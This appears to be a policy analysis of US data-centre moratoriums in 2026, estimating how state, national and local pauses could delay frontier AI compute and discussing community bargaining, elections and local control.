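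Newer models don't yet resolve how much frontier progress depends on compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI can take over research from people, but leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, the factor most relevant to data centres. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, existing estimates of the returns to research come from years when compute was growing fast, so they may count gains from compute as gains from researchers' work.

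Each day of delay in the worked example would also hold back more progress in such a period. If AI progress became three times as fast, a one-week delay would hold back as much progress as a three-week delay does now, even if e stayed the same.

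## Statewide and national pauses

A developer that loses a vote in one county can usually apply in another, but a statewide pause rules out every county in the state. If several large states pause in the same year, developers have to compete for sites in the remaining states, and displacement (d) falls. In 2026, New York, Texas and Oregon paused some data-centre approvals. That November, voters in several of the largest markets elected governors who had promised pauses.

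### Why it matters whether states act together

Suppose a company plans one campus in each of ten states, and each state has a 20% chance of pausing approvals. On average, the company will lose two campuses. It also has three spare sites in states that are sure to stay open.

If each state decides independently, the company usually loses three campuses or fewer, which its spare sites can replace, and its average shortage is only about 0.16 of a campus. If all ten states react to the same national mood, the company has a one-in-five chance of losing every campus, which would leave it seven short, and otherwise loses none. The average shortage is then 1.4 campuses, nearly nine times as large, even though the risk in each state is the same in both cases.

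Real states fall somewhere in between, though 2026 gave some signs that pauses spread. Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that when New York announced its pause in July, AI advocates feared it would embolden Democrats elsewhere. Capstone's *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message* (2026) suggested that steps by Texas and Pennsylvania could inspire other governors to attach conditions to new projects. In New Mexico, four Democratic legislators proposed a statewide moratorium in July, which colleagues told them was "dead on arrival". By December the governor-elect supported a pause and lawmakers were discussing an 18-month one, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

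This sequence doesn't prove that one state's pause caused the next. A Gallup poll in May had already found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their communities, so governors in different states were responding to similar voters.

Investors can also react before a state acts. A 20% chance of a one-year pause adds an expected 2.4 months to a project that still needs its permits, and a lender may prefer a state with less risk. The investment bank Jefferies ranks states in five tiers of political risk to data centres, according to Doan, Ford and Eckhouse in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*. Before the election, Jefferies said that a victory for Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor of Texas, would move the state from Tier 3 to Tier 4. But the threat of a pause can speed projects up, because developers have a reason to get their permits before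 it begins.

### What the states did in 2026

Maine nearly enacted the first statewide pause. Its bill, LD 307, would have stopped approvals for data centres above 20 MW until 2027 while a council studied their effects. According to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*, Governor Janet Mills broadly supported the aim but vetoed the bill in April because it did not exempt a data centre planned for Jay, a town where a mill had closed in 2023. The legislature failed to override the veto. Mills then barred data centres from the state's business tax incentives and created an advisory council (McGuireWoods, 2026).

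On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which places a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centres that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more, while the state writes permanent rules. The law firm Linklaters notes that nearly 12 GW of data centres were waiting to connect to New York's grid in May. SemiAnalysis expected the pause to delay only 0.8 GW, about 7% of that queue.

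Pennsylvania set conditions on data-centre permits instead of pausing them. The state issues permits only to projects that have the local government's consent, and in August it formalised its requirements as the GRID standards. BNP Paribas analysts quoted by S&P Global thought the directives could delay grid connections by several months. Developers who meet the conditions can still go ahead without waiting for a permit suspension to end.

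Oregon had already frozen data-centre development on state land. On 9 October it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until 1 July 2027, according to Barkin and colleagues.

### Texas's two pauses

On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres seeking a grid connection and barred any more from proceeding until the audit was complete. ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, responded the same day by suspending Batch Zero, its first joint study of large power users. It also stopped giving data centres of 75 MW or more permission to start drawing power, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

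The order did not affect data centres under construction that already had approval to connect. It also exempted those outside ERCOT's territory and those that generated all their own power, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). A developer could therefore avoid the pause by building a gas plant. On 21 September, Abbott made that harder by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's air regulator, to stop issuing permits for data centres during the audit.

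The permit freeze lasted eight weeks and had many gaps. Within days, TCEQ mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant for data centres, according to a report by two environmental groups cited in Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026). Abbott's press secretary said that no permits had been approved. The Houston Chronicle later reviewed 14 data-centre projects and found that construction had progressed on at least six, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*. Some developers relied on permits that TCEQ had not suspended, and others had no active permit. The companies said they had complied with the agency's orders.

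TCEQ resumed issuing permits on 16 November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. ERCOT's audit was still unfinished. The first permit after the freeze appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project.

National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that the separate grid pause had been lifted. On 3 December ERCOT was still working on the audit. It had replies from 95% of the projects and planned to complete its reports by 10 December and present them to the state's utility commissioners on 17 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

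ERCOT's preliminary sorting gives some idea of what the audit may do. In September it conditionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66.4 GW, in its top tier and excluded 373 projects, totalling 302.2 GW, from Batch Zero. Most of the excluded projects were probably speculative, so removing them should do little to slow frontier AI. Mondaq's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement For Data Center Projects* explains that, under the old system, ERCOT studied large requests one at a time and had to repeat its studies when other projects changed. A shorter list would need fewer repeat studies, which could even help serious developers.

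The audit is less likely to stop projects over noise or water use. State regulators told a Texas House committee in August that they had no explicit authority over either and would rely on voluntary statements from developers, according to Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026).

### How much capacity the pauses could delay in 2028

Two days before the November elections, Barkin and colleagues published scenarios for 2028. SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add 62.2 GW that year, close to 30% of it in Texas. The researchers looked at the 13 states with the largest expected additions, excluding Virginia and Mississippi, which had no state elections. Ten of the 13 were electing a governor. Of the 20 nominees for governor, nine wanted a pause on new construction and 11 wanted conditions.

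If a candidate who favoured a pause won in every state where one was running, those states would contain about 30 GW of the capacity planned for 2028. If the less restrictive candidate won each race, states with a winner who favoured a pause would contain 5.7 GW, mostly in Ohio and Oregon, where both nominees wanted a pause.

Dividing these amounts by a year's expected additions gives an upper limit on the delay to American compute. For 30 GW, the limit is 365 × 30 ÷ 62.2, or about 176 days.

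| Capacity that misses 2028, with no replacement | GW | Days of US growth |
|---|---|---|
| All states where a candidate who wanted a pause could win | 30 | 176 |
| Texas alone | Up to 18.7 | Up to 110 |
| States still exposed if the less restrictive candidates won | 5.7 | 33 |
| Rystad Energy's estimate for a renewed Texas freeze | 3 | 18 |

The real delay would be well below 176 days, because a permit freeze can only stop projects that still need a permit. Rystad estimates that such projects make up 16% of the planned capacity it expects developers to build. The share is probably higher for 2028 capacity alone, because construction on most of it had not begun by November.

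A pause can also end early enough for a project to be finished in the year it was due. SemiAnalysis estimated that if Texas kept its permit freeze until new rules passed by the legislature took effect, approvals would resume five to nine months later than if they restarted in December. If every Texas project due in 2028 slipped by that much, American compute would be about 1.5 to 2.7 months behind schedule, because Texas accounts for only about 30% of the additions.

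Developers would replace some of the lost capacity too. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research, whom Doan and colleagues quote, estimated that Hinojosa's win put 13 GW in Texas at immediate risk. He expected projects with power, permits and steel to continue, and those with power but no state environmental permits to slip by 12 to 18 months. Projects with neither would "probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". Oklahoma's legislature has also considered a moratorium, so that state may not remain an alternative.

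For a rough estimate, suppose that 16% of the 30 GW misses 2028, other sites replace 30% of the loss, and progress slips by 0.6 days for each day that compute slips. Frontier progress is then delayed by about 12 days, or about 37 days if half of the 30 GW misses the year. The 30% replacement share is a guess, and is lower than for a single refusal because several large markets would be closed at once and developers would have little time to move.

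These estimates also depend on the forecast that the country will add 62.2 GW in 2028. If it adds less, each missing gigawatt sets it back by more days. The estimates leave out pauses that other states might adopt during 2027.

### Who won, and what has happened since

Hinojosa defeated Abbott on 3 November and became the first Democrat to win the Texas governorship in more than three decades. Democrats also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Amy Acton, who won in Ohio, had called for a conditional moratorium that would let developers build once they met a list of requirements. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who won in Georgia, had called for a moratorium. Pennsylvania re-elected Josh Shapiro, who favours conditions on data centres. Democrats also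 won both houses of Congress.

The outcome was much closer to SemiAnalysis's high scenario than to its low one, because Texas alone has more than half of the 30 GW. Voters also decided 41 local and state measures on data centres in ten states, and all but one of the votes favoured restricting the industry, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026).

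None of this has yet led to a new statewide pause in Texas, Ohio or Georgia. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January. Two days after the election she told CNN that Texas should stop building data centres until it has laws to protect residents, but she later said she did not think she could stop projects that already had approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Developers have nine weeks to obtain permits between the end of Abbott's permit freeze and her inauguration, so her pause may cover less capacity than the November estimates assumed.

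Hinojosa needs other officials to cooperate. John Hall of the Houston Advanced Research Center told Texas Public Radio that a governor can largely extend a moratorium on her own authority. But Abbott appointed the leaders of TCEQ and the utility commission, who serve six-year terms. Hinojosa's first TCEQ appointment may come in January or not until September 2027. Ending tax breaks and giving communities more power over projects will require the legislature, where Republicans still control the Senate.

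The Senate may act anyway. Senator Charles Perry and 15 joint authors, together a majority of the chamber, filed SB 338 on 12 November. The bill would set rules on cooling, water reporting, the grid and tax abatements from 1 September 2027. If Hinojosa accepts a law of this kind, her pause could end within months of her taking office. If she insists on more local control, it could last longer.

The White House's reaction was mild for an administration that had treated data centres as a national priority. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said there was "plenty of room for data center growth to continue" and reportedly added that communities should decide (Freedom Bunker, *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says 'Communities' Should Decide*, 2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the company would keep investing to meet demand and keep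 building relationships with communities. She also spoke of working more closely with existing data-centre operators, which would be a sensible response to a shortage of new sites, but she didn't say OpenAI was cutting its compute plans.

### What share prices can show

Shares in data-centre companies fell after the election. On Wednesday 4 November, Core Scientific lost 11.6% and Iren lost 12.5%, according to The Standard's *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates the power of data center opponents*. By midday on Thursday, the Nasdaq index was down more than 5% and a Morgan Stanley index of specialist AI cloud companies had fallen 12%, Freedom Bunker reported.

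Share prices are useful because investors lose money if they misjudge a pause, and they react within hours, years before anyone can count the missing data centres. But a price responds only to the part of the news that investors had not expected:

Observed fall = full effect × (1 − the probability investors had already given the event)

If investors had given Hinojosa a 30% chance and a share fell 12% when she won, her victory reduced the company's value by about 17% compared with a certain defeat. A share could therefore fall only slightly after an important event if everyone expected it. Some commentators said after the election that investors had already priced in the risk of tighter rules.

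It is also hard to separate the pauses from other news. The election changed control of Congress as well as several states, and the Nasdaq had already been falling over the previous month as investors worried about spending and overcapacity. Comparing companies helps a little. Asianet Newsable's *Texas Goes Blue* cites a trading firm's view that Iren has substantial exposure to Texas, while Applied Digital's main AI campuses are elsewhere. In early trading Iren fell 4.3% and Applied Digital 3%. Most of Iren's early fall therefore seems to reflect something that affected both companies, such as lower demand for AI or fear of pauses in other states, though two companies on one night are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

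The larger problem is that share prices measure profits, not the pace of AI. If new sites become scarce, a company with many unbuilt campuses loses, but one with finished data centres can charge higher rents. Shares in large cloud companies fell by 1% or less in the same early trading, and Nvidia's were flat. These moves could mean that some builders lose while the total supply of compute changes little, but they could also reflect a real slowdown that leaves the largest companies' profits intact.

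A fall in share prices can slow construction. Smaller developers that raise money by selling shares get less for each one, and lenders may charge higher interest. This would reduce compute even if Hinojosa's pause never took effect, though the reduction would be small if prices recovered quickly. Goldman Sachs expected any halts to be short-lived.

### The federal bill and building abroad

In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214). The reasons Sanders gave included existential risk from AI, the loss of jobs, and the loss of ordinary people's political power.

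The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Democrats will control Congress from January, but President Trump can veto it until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If the bill did become law, it would have a much larger effect than any one state's pause.

SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 38 GW in 2027, out of about 50 GW worldwide. If the country lost a full year's additions and nobody replaced them abroad, the world's compute would fall about nine months behind. Frontier progress would be delayed by between five and six months if e is 0.6, or by about eight months if e is 0.9, which is more likely for such a large loss.

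A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. If the law let companies finish the buildings they had begun, a one-year pause would therefore mainly reduce the capacity that opens in the following two years.

Companies could replace part of the loss by building abroad, as when Singapore's pause sent developers to Johor. But Singapore lost only about 450 MW in three years. To replace 38 GW in one year, the rest of the world would have to add 50 GW instead of 12 GW, more than four times as much. Companies could not find enough sites, power and workers for that in a year or two. Over five years or more, they might replace a large part of the loss, particularly if factories kept producing chips that could only be installed abroad.

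If the bill's export condition stops companies from sending AI chips to countries without similar rules, they could not simply install chips meant for American data centres there, and displacement would be much lower. The condition might also give other governments a reason to adopt such rules. However, the United States has less control over chips that foreign companies design, so the condition would hold back American developers more than those in China. Enforcing it would also require cooperation from countries that want the data centres for themselves.

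### Would a national pause make AI safer?

Supporters mainly argue that a pause would give governments more time. AI systems have been improving faster than governments have been writing rules for them. A delay of 6 to 12 months could let legislators pass those rules, or leave the most important decisions to a later administration that may handle them better.

A second argument is that the bill could build political will even if it doesn't pass. When a well-known senator proposes to stop construction, other politicians can discuss limits on AI without seeming extreme. New Mexico's moratorium quickly went from hopeless to mainstream, which suggests that opinion about data centres can change fast. But candidates there and in Texas campaigned mostly on electricity bills, water and local control, so their success is weak evidence that voters also want to slow AI research.

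Some people who share Sanders's fear of existential risk oppose his bill, partly because companies could continue their research in the data centres they already have. This would reduce the pause's effect but probably not eliminate it, since the simulated halts in the AI Futures Model still delayed fully automated coding by one to nine years.

Critics also worry that companies that had stored chips and improved their algorithms during a ban could train much more powerful systems within months of its end, with less warning than steady growth would have given. Such a jump is most likely after a short ban. During a long one, buyers would cancel orders rather than store chips that lose most of their value in about three years, and chip makers would cut production. Companies would then need years to build up their compute again.

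A related objection is that a national pause lets competitors catch up. Chinese developers would keep building, and companies that release models for anyone to download could reach abilities that only the leaders have today. Someone who trusts the leading American developers more than their rivals could therefore consider a pause harmful even if it slowed the frontier. The usual reply is to propose an international treaty under which governments would monitor one another's data centres. Many of the critics also want such a treaty, and disagree with Sanders mainly about whether a domestic ban makes one more likely.

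The objection that has changed most since March is that the bill would turn AI safety into a left-wing cause. Opponents feared that voters would connect safety with environmental complaints and with one party, making later regulation harder to pass. But opposition to data centres is not confined to the left. Abbott, a Republican, imposed two pauses, and Barkin and colleagues found that support for pauses among the nominees for governor was split about evenly between the parties.

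The critics may still be right about safety. Hinojosa wants developers to pay for the grid connections they need, give up tax breaks and give communities more say. A company can meet all these demands without changing the AI systems it trains. Once developers accept such terms, many people who now support a pause would have no reason to continue it, even if Congress had not used the time to regulate AI.

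## What the evidence means for community participation

Residents take part in data-centre decisions for at least four reasons. Many want to protect their electricity bills, water, quiet and air. Some want a share of the gains, such as tax revenue or credits on their bills, in return for accepting a data centre. Some want to slow AI. Others want to send a message to the state or federal government, which has powers that a county lacks.

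Under typical assumptions, one refusal delays frontier AI by 10 or 11 hours. This is a good reason not to expect much from a refusal meant to slow AI. It has little bearing on other aims, such as preventing noise from gas turbines, because the noise would be the same whether or not the owner could have put the turbines in another county.

The evidence also weakens a common objection to local participation. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business AWS, warned in October 2026 that America "could be writing its own losing ticket" in the AI race if it enacts the 100 or more moratoriums under consideration, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon promises more local funding and less secrecy around data centers*. He was describing their combined effect, and a single county that requires quieter cooling fans will make almost no difference to that race.

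### Which reasons people give

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March 2026 that 71% of adults opposed building an AI data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Fourteen percent said they disliked or distrusted AI, and 12% worried about it replacing workers, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*.

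Protecting local interests is by far the most common reason people give for opposing data centres. The blogger Masley estimates that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI. The estimate is a range because Gallup did not say how far its two AI categories overlap. Some of these opponents may want AI's owners to pay more tax or protect jobs, without wanting to slow AI.

Some commentators think these answers hide people's real motives. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people dislike AI, technology companies, big money and new construction, and then look for reasons to object. A poll by the firm Milltown supports part of this. It found that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data centre did (Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). However, living near one was unlikely to predict much, because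 only 8% of the opponents in that poll knew of a data centre near their home (Axios, *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, 2026).

Masley thinks people mostly mean what they say. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) gives his view some support. Local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Frequent users of AI were also about as opposed as people who never used it. Both explanations may be partly right. Distrust of AI could make some people more likely to oppose a data centre, while news about bills and water could explain why opposition grew so quickly.

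A concern can be common without deciding whether people support a data centre. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 58.8% of respondents said that higher energy or water prices would be on their mind if a developer proposed a data centre nearby, and only 27.1% said the same of jobs. But Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that concerns about quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices in a poll overseen by the Harvard researcher Stephen Ansolabehere. A developer who offers only cheaper power may therefore persuade few people.

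Secrecy is a larger complaint online than in Gallup's results. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts by stance. Of the opponents' arguments, 42.8% concerned resources and 34.2% concerned secrecy and how officials chose sites. Reddit users are not a representative sample, but people who follow a local dispute closely may well notice things survey respondents would not.

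Many people would accept a data centre on the right terms. In July 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters about a project that disclosed its electricity use, paid for its own grid equipment and went through a public review. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 58% would let it go ahead and 24% would stop it. ARI is an advocacy group that favours such rules, and the question followed several others about the possible harms of data centres and safeguards against them. The question also did not say that the project would be near the respondent's home. The 58% is probably too high for a real local proposal, but it suggests that much of the opposition is negotiable.

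### The price of delay

A refusal that costs the AI industry hours can cost one developer months. Other companies' projects continue, so the industry hardly notices, but the developer has to find another site, apply again and wait. It should be willing to pay for approval up to roughly this amount:

Highest payment = months of delay avoided × profit lost per month + extra cost of the next-best site

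Suppose a 1 GW campus would earn its owner $1 billion a year in profit, and that profit lost to a delay is never recovered. If the next-best site would open six months later at the same cost, the developer should be willing to pay up to $500 million to avoid moving. If residents need less than that to make up for the harm they expect, both sides can gain from a deal, and the price depends on how well each negotiates.

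The $1 billion is only an illustration. It is much less than the rent for a gigawatt of computing, because most of the rent pays for chips and running costs. A developer may also recover some of the lost income by operating the campus for longer.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000. Paying that to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million, just under three months' profit in the example. But $10,000 would be enough for only about half of those people, and 22% wanted more than $1 million each. Survey answers also aren't binding, so people might accept less in a real negotiation, or refuse any payment.

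The formula also shows how displacement limits the amount a town can ask for. If the next county has a site that would open only one month later, the most the developer should pay falls from $500 million to $83 million. The easy alternatives that keep AI development on pace also let the developer avoid paying a high price. Neighbouring counties could get more if they agreed on minimum terms and all kept to them.

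A community's threat to refuse a permit also has to be credible. Clark and Halsey (2026) describe developers and landowners suing local governments that turn them down, and Saline Township settled within a month of such a lawsuit. US Supreme Court rulings also require any money or land that a government demands in return for a permit to be related and roughly proportionate to the project's effects. Larger payments therefore tend to come through agreements that the developer signs voluntarily.

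A developer has more to lose once it has spent money on the site. Oracle made its $600 million offer to Doña Ana County when the buildings at Project Jupiter were nearly finished. Most towns vote much earlier, when the developer can still leave cheaply. After that vote, they have little say unless they control a later approval.

### What communities have obtained

Lancaster, Pennsylvania, has one of the most detailed agreements, for a $6 billion data centre that the cloud company CoreWeave will use. Compound Impact, a newsletter that favours such agreements, lists the terms:

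- The data centre uses only clean energy, under 10-year contracts.
- It may use no more than 20,000 gallons of water a day.
- Independent checks cover noise and air quality.
- The developer pays $20 million into a community fund, and the city gives no tax incentives.
- Any future owner has to keep to the terms, and a court can enforce the environmental ones.

The council approved it 6–1. The community fund is about 0.3% of the project's cost, so the limits on water and noise may be worth more to the neighbours than the money. Compound Impact wrote in early 2026 that no other AI data centre in the country had a community benefits agreement, though Saline's settlement contains some similar promises.

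Residents have also won changes in who pays for the grid. Oregon requires data centres of 20 MW or more to pay their own share, and its largest utility raised their bills by 30%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*. Seven large companies, including OpenAI, signed a pledge at the White House in March 2026 to cover their own energy costs. Thubron, in *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*, calls the pledge voluntary and difficult to enforce. Barkin and colleagues expect companies to eventually pay for the infrastructure they need anyway. They say developers have begun offering credits on household electricity bills, as Oracle has in New Mexico.

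Amazon announced in October that AWS no longer uses non-disclosure agreements with government agencies. These agreements had stopped officials from telling residents about projects. Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026) reports that elected officials in South Bend, Indiana, said they too could not get answers from local government employees who had signed one. Existing agreements stay in force. The policy's effect is less clear when a contractor negotiates for Amazon, as one did in Wharton County, Texas. Infobae says Amazon did not answer a question about contractors, while The Indian Express reports that Amazon promised to try to keep outside developers' agreements from limiting what the company or a government can say.

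Residents also cannot bargain well over water or noise if secrecy keeps them from knowing how much to expect. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) notes that researchers' estimates of these effects vary widely because companies keep the data to themselves.

Amazon also pledged more than $1 billion over five years to the communities that host its data centres. The pledge includes efficiency upgrades for 30,000 homes, which Amazon expects will save each household about $700 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon ends secret data center pacts and pledges $1 billion*. It averages about $200 million a year, or about 0.1% of the $220 billion that Amazon plans to spend in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips.

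These offers have not won general consent. A Quinnipiac poll released the week of Amazon's announcement found 71% opposed to a local AI data centre, up from 65% in March, according to The Indian Express. Amazon's offer came too late to affect that result, but the White House pledge and Microsoft's promise to stop using non-disclosure agreements had been public for months. Opposition might have risen further without them. The writer Jasmine Sun, quoted in the LessWrong essay, met residents who answered "I don't believe them" to claims about cooling systems, taxes and jobs. A court-enforceable limit with independent checks is probably worth more to such residents than a larger promise.

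Some voters have ruled out negotiation over data centres. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ballot measure that permanently bans them, Spotlight PA (2026) reported.

### "If not here, then elsewhere"

Supporters of a project often tell residents that a refusal is pointless because the developer will build somewhere else. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) describes research in which many voters expected companies to build data centres whatever communities said. The supporters' claim is mostly right as a prediction about a single refusal made years before a data centre would open, but it does not settle whether a town is responsible for what it approves.

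Supporters of a data centre can argue that refusing it gives up tax revenue and jobs while leaving the world much as it was. Opponents can reply that people don't usually accept this excuse, since a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a child is still to blame if the shop next door would have done the same. But selling alcohol to a child is already wrong, whereas a data centre is a lawful business that many people find useful, so the comparison will persuade only someone who already thinks that building frontier AI is wrong or that this particular data centre would do serious harm. The town's decision also makes a small difference, because some of the capacity it refuses will not be built elsewhere.

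People who want to avoid noise or water shortages want the data centre built somewhere else, so the argument that a blocked project will move fails against them. It works better against efforts to protect electricity bills. The AI Now Institute points out that a data centre in one town can raise bills for every customer of the same utility. If a project moves to the next town, the first town may pay for the power lines without getting any of the tax revenue. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports an advocacy group's estimate that data centres passed on $1.9 billion of costs in Virginia and $1.3 billion in Ohio.

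A refusal can also push a data centre towards people who are less able to resist it. According to the AI Now Institute, the project that left Memphis for Mississippi still affected the air of many of the same people, but under a different state's rules. Developers that pay for consent will find it cheaper in poorer places. In the University of Virginia survey, people in households earning under $75,000 wanted a median of $10,000 to support a data centre, while those in households earning over $150,000 wanted $50,000.

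No one seems to have studied whether refused projects end up in poorer or less regulated places. Even if they do, the new hosts may want them. Marana's council approved two campuses unanimously, and a poor county may need the tax revenue more than a rich one. A town worried about shifting the harm elsewhere can accept the project with strict conditions, or support state rules that would also apply to the next town.

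The LessWrong essay similarly argues that blocking construction in America sends chips to places such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which would be worse even for people worried about existential risk. This is a reasonable concern about a national ban, but a developer refused by one county will usually look for another American site first.

**Small chances of a large effect.** One vote hardly ever decides an election, yet voting can still be worthwhile because the result affects so many people. Similarly, a county's refusal might be the one that comes after the industry has used up its spare sites. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this for a 1 GW campus that would certainly have opened. The refusal then removes 0.1 GW on average. If the industry adds 50 GW a year and progress slips by 0.6 days for each day that compute slips, the average delay is

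365 × 0.1 ÷ 50 × 0.6 = 0.44 days

This is the same 10 or 11 hours as before. The small chance of a large effect is a good reason not to call the effect zero, but it does not raise the average.

A refusal could also influence other governments. If it raised the chance of a group of state pauses by one percentage point, and those pauses would delay frontier AI by 12 days, it would add almost three hours to the expected delay. One percentage point is a guess, and probably too high for a small town. A refusal could backfire by giving a state legislature a reason to take the decision away from counties.

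Whether a ten-hour delay is worth the effort depends on what a person thinks of AI. Someone who considers AI a danger to everyone may reasonably spend an evening at a hearing to seek that delay. Giving up a large part of a county's future tax revenue for that purpose alone is much harder to justify, and a neighbour who hopes AI will speed up medical research would consider the delay a harm.

### What each forum can decide

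| Forum | What it can decide | Main limit for residents |
|---|---|---|
| Town or county zoning hearing | Site, size, noise, cooling and sometimes tax breaks | No vote on projects allowed by right, and developers can sue |
| State air-permit hearing | Generators, turbines and emission limits | General opposition to data centres carries little weight |
| Utility commission case | Power contracts and who pays for the grid | Technical evidence, some of it confidential |
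| Local ballot measure | A ban or restriction for a whole town | Usually a yes-or-no choice, with no bargaining |
| State legislature | Cost sharing, disclosure, tax breaks, pauses and the powers of local governments | Slow, and can override towns |
| Congress | National rules for data centres and for AI itself | One town has very little influence |

Someone worried about noise should go to the zoning hearing, but someone worried about bills may achieve more in a utility case, though these attract less attention. Local boards can also do more than approve or refuse. Longmont, Colorado, capped data centres' electricity use at 5% of the region's grid, or 100 MW, according to Westword.

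Public hearings give officials a one-sided picture of opinion, because people who mildly support a project rarely attend to say so. Udinmwen's *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (2026) reports a study of hundreds of local meetings, which found that 90% of public comments on data centres were negative. National polls since August have found less opposition, between 57% and 75%. The lower figure comes from Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, and the higher is a Heatmap figure cited in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026).

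How much residents can do depends on the law as well as on what they think. Researchers at Caltech found similar support for a statewide ban in Texas and Michigan, but only one county in Texas had a ban, compared with 12 in Michigan. A likely reason is that Texas counties generally lack zoning power.

Communities can signal their views effectively in several of these forums. The small town of Lochbuie, Colorado, adopted a five-year moratorium, the longest in the state, and its mayor said he wanted to "set a precedent" for Colorado, according to Westword. Such a signal can matter even if no developer ever wanted to build in the town, but it can be hard to interpret. A legislator cannot tell from a moratorium whether residents want lower bills, a share of the profits or slower AI, and may respond to the wrong demand. Residents who want AI regulation would do better to say so in the text of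 a resolution.

No prominent local permit seems to have set conditions on AI development. The reported terms for Lancaster, Saline Township and Project Jupiter cover matters such as water, power, money and buildings, and none limits which models a company may train or requires safety tests. Local governments have authority over land use and its effects on neighbours, so a condition on a model's abilities could be challenged in court. Local governments also could not easily check compliance, and the company could train the model at another site. A town could more realistically ask the developer to disclose who will use the campus and whether they will train models there.

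### Who should have the final say

The main argument for a local veto is that people who live with the noise and the power lines should be able to refuse them. A poll reported by The Center Square found that 68% of voters thought communities should be able to limit data centres that strain local resources, while 22% thought they should accept the trade-offs for the sake of growth and technology. A veto also gives a town bargaining power, because a developer has much less reason to offer anything to a town that can't refuse the project.

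Supporters of preemption reply that a county bears most of the local burden but gets only a tiny part of the national benefit, so it will refuse projects that are good for the country. The refused British wind farms suggest this happens. But South Dakota, unlike West Virginia, has passed a law protecting local control, according to Compound Impact.

The evidence on delay weakens the case for preemption, at least where the aim is to speed up AI. If one county's refusal delays frontier AI by a few hours, overriding it saves only those hours. The case is stronger when many places refuse at once, but by then preemption may be politically difficult. Texas gave its counties little power over data centres, and its voters raised the issue in the governor's race instead. A state could reduce the conflict by requiring developers to compensate their neighbours. A Pennsylvania measure, HB 1834, requires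 community benefits agreements for data centres above 150 MW, but Compound Impact notes that it gives towns no money for the experts they would need to negotiate one.

Brookings wants governments to concentrate on overseeing data centres. It says moratoriums will not slow projects already under way, and are useful only if officials use the time to collect data, make companies disclose more and negotiate benefits. This is sensible advice for a town that has already adopted a moratorium, but it may underrate the bargaining power a town gets from threatening one. Amazon made its offers while more than 100 places were considering moratoriums, and had less reason to make them before then.

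Jacobin argues for democratic oversight of AI and adds that moratoriums would probably increase the concentration of wealth they are meant to prevent. Oversight could also affect what a company builds, whereas a local refusal mostly changes where it builds. But national oversight of this kind hardly exists yet, while people can already take part in zoning hearings. The LessWrong essay makes the related point that a data centre is something physical that people can hope to act against.

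The AI Now Institute wants both national and local governments to act. It proposes a national moratorium with a clause letting states and towns set stricter rules than the federal government. National standards would stop developers from moving to places with almost no rules. Developers could still choose the least strict county, but residents there would at least have the national protections.

Most Americans share the view of residents who want stricter control of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68% of Americans, including 58% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate it. The overall share did not change between spring and summer 2026, while opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points.
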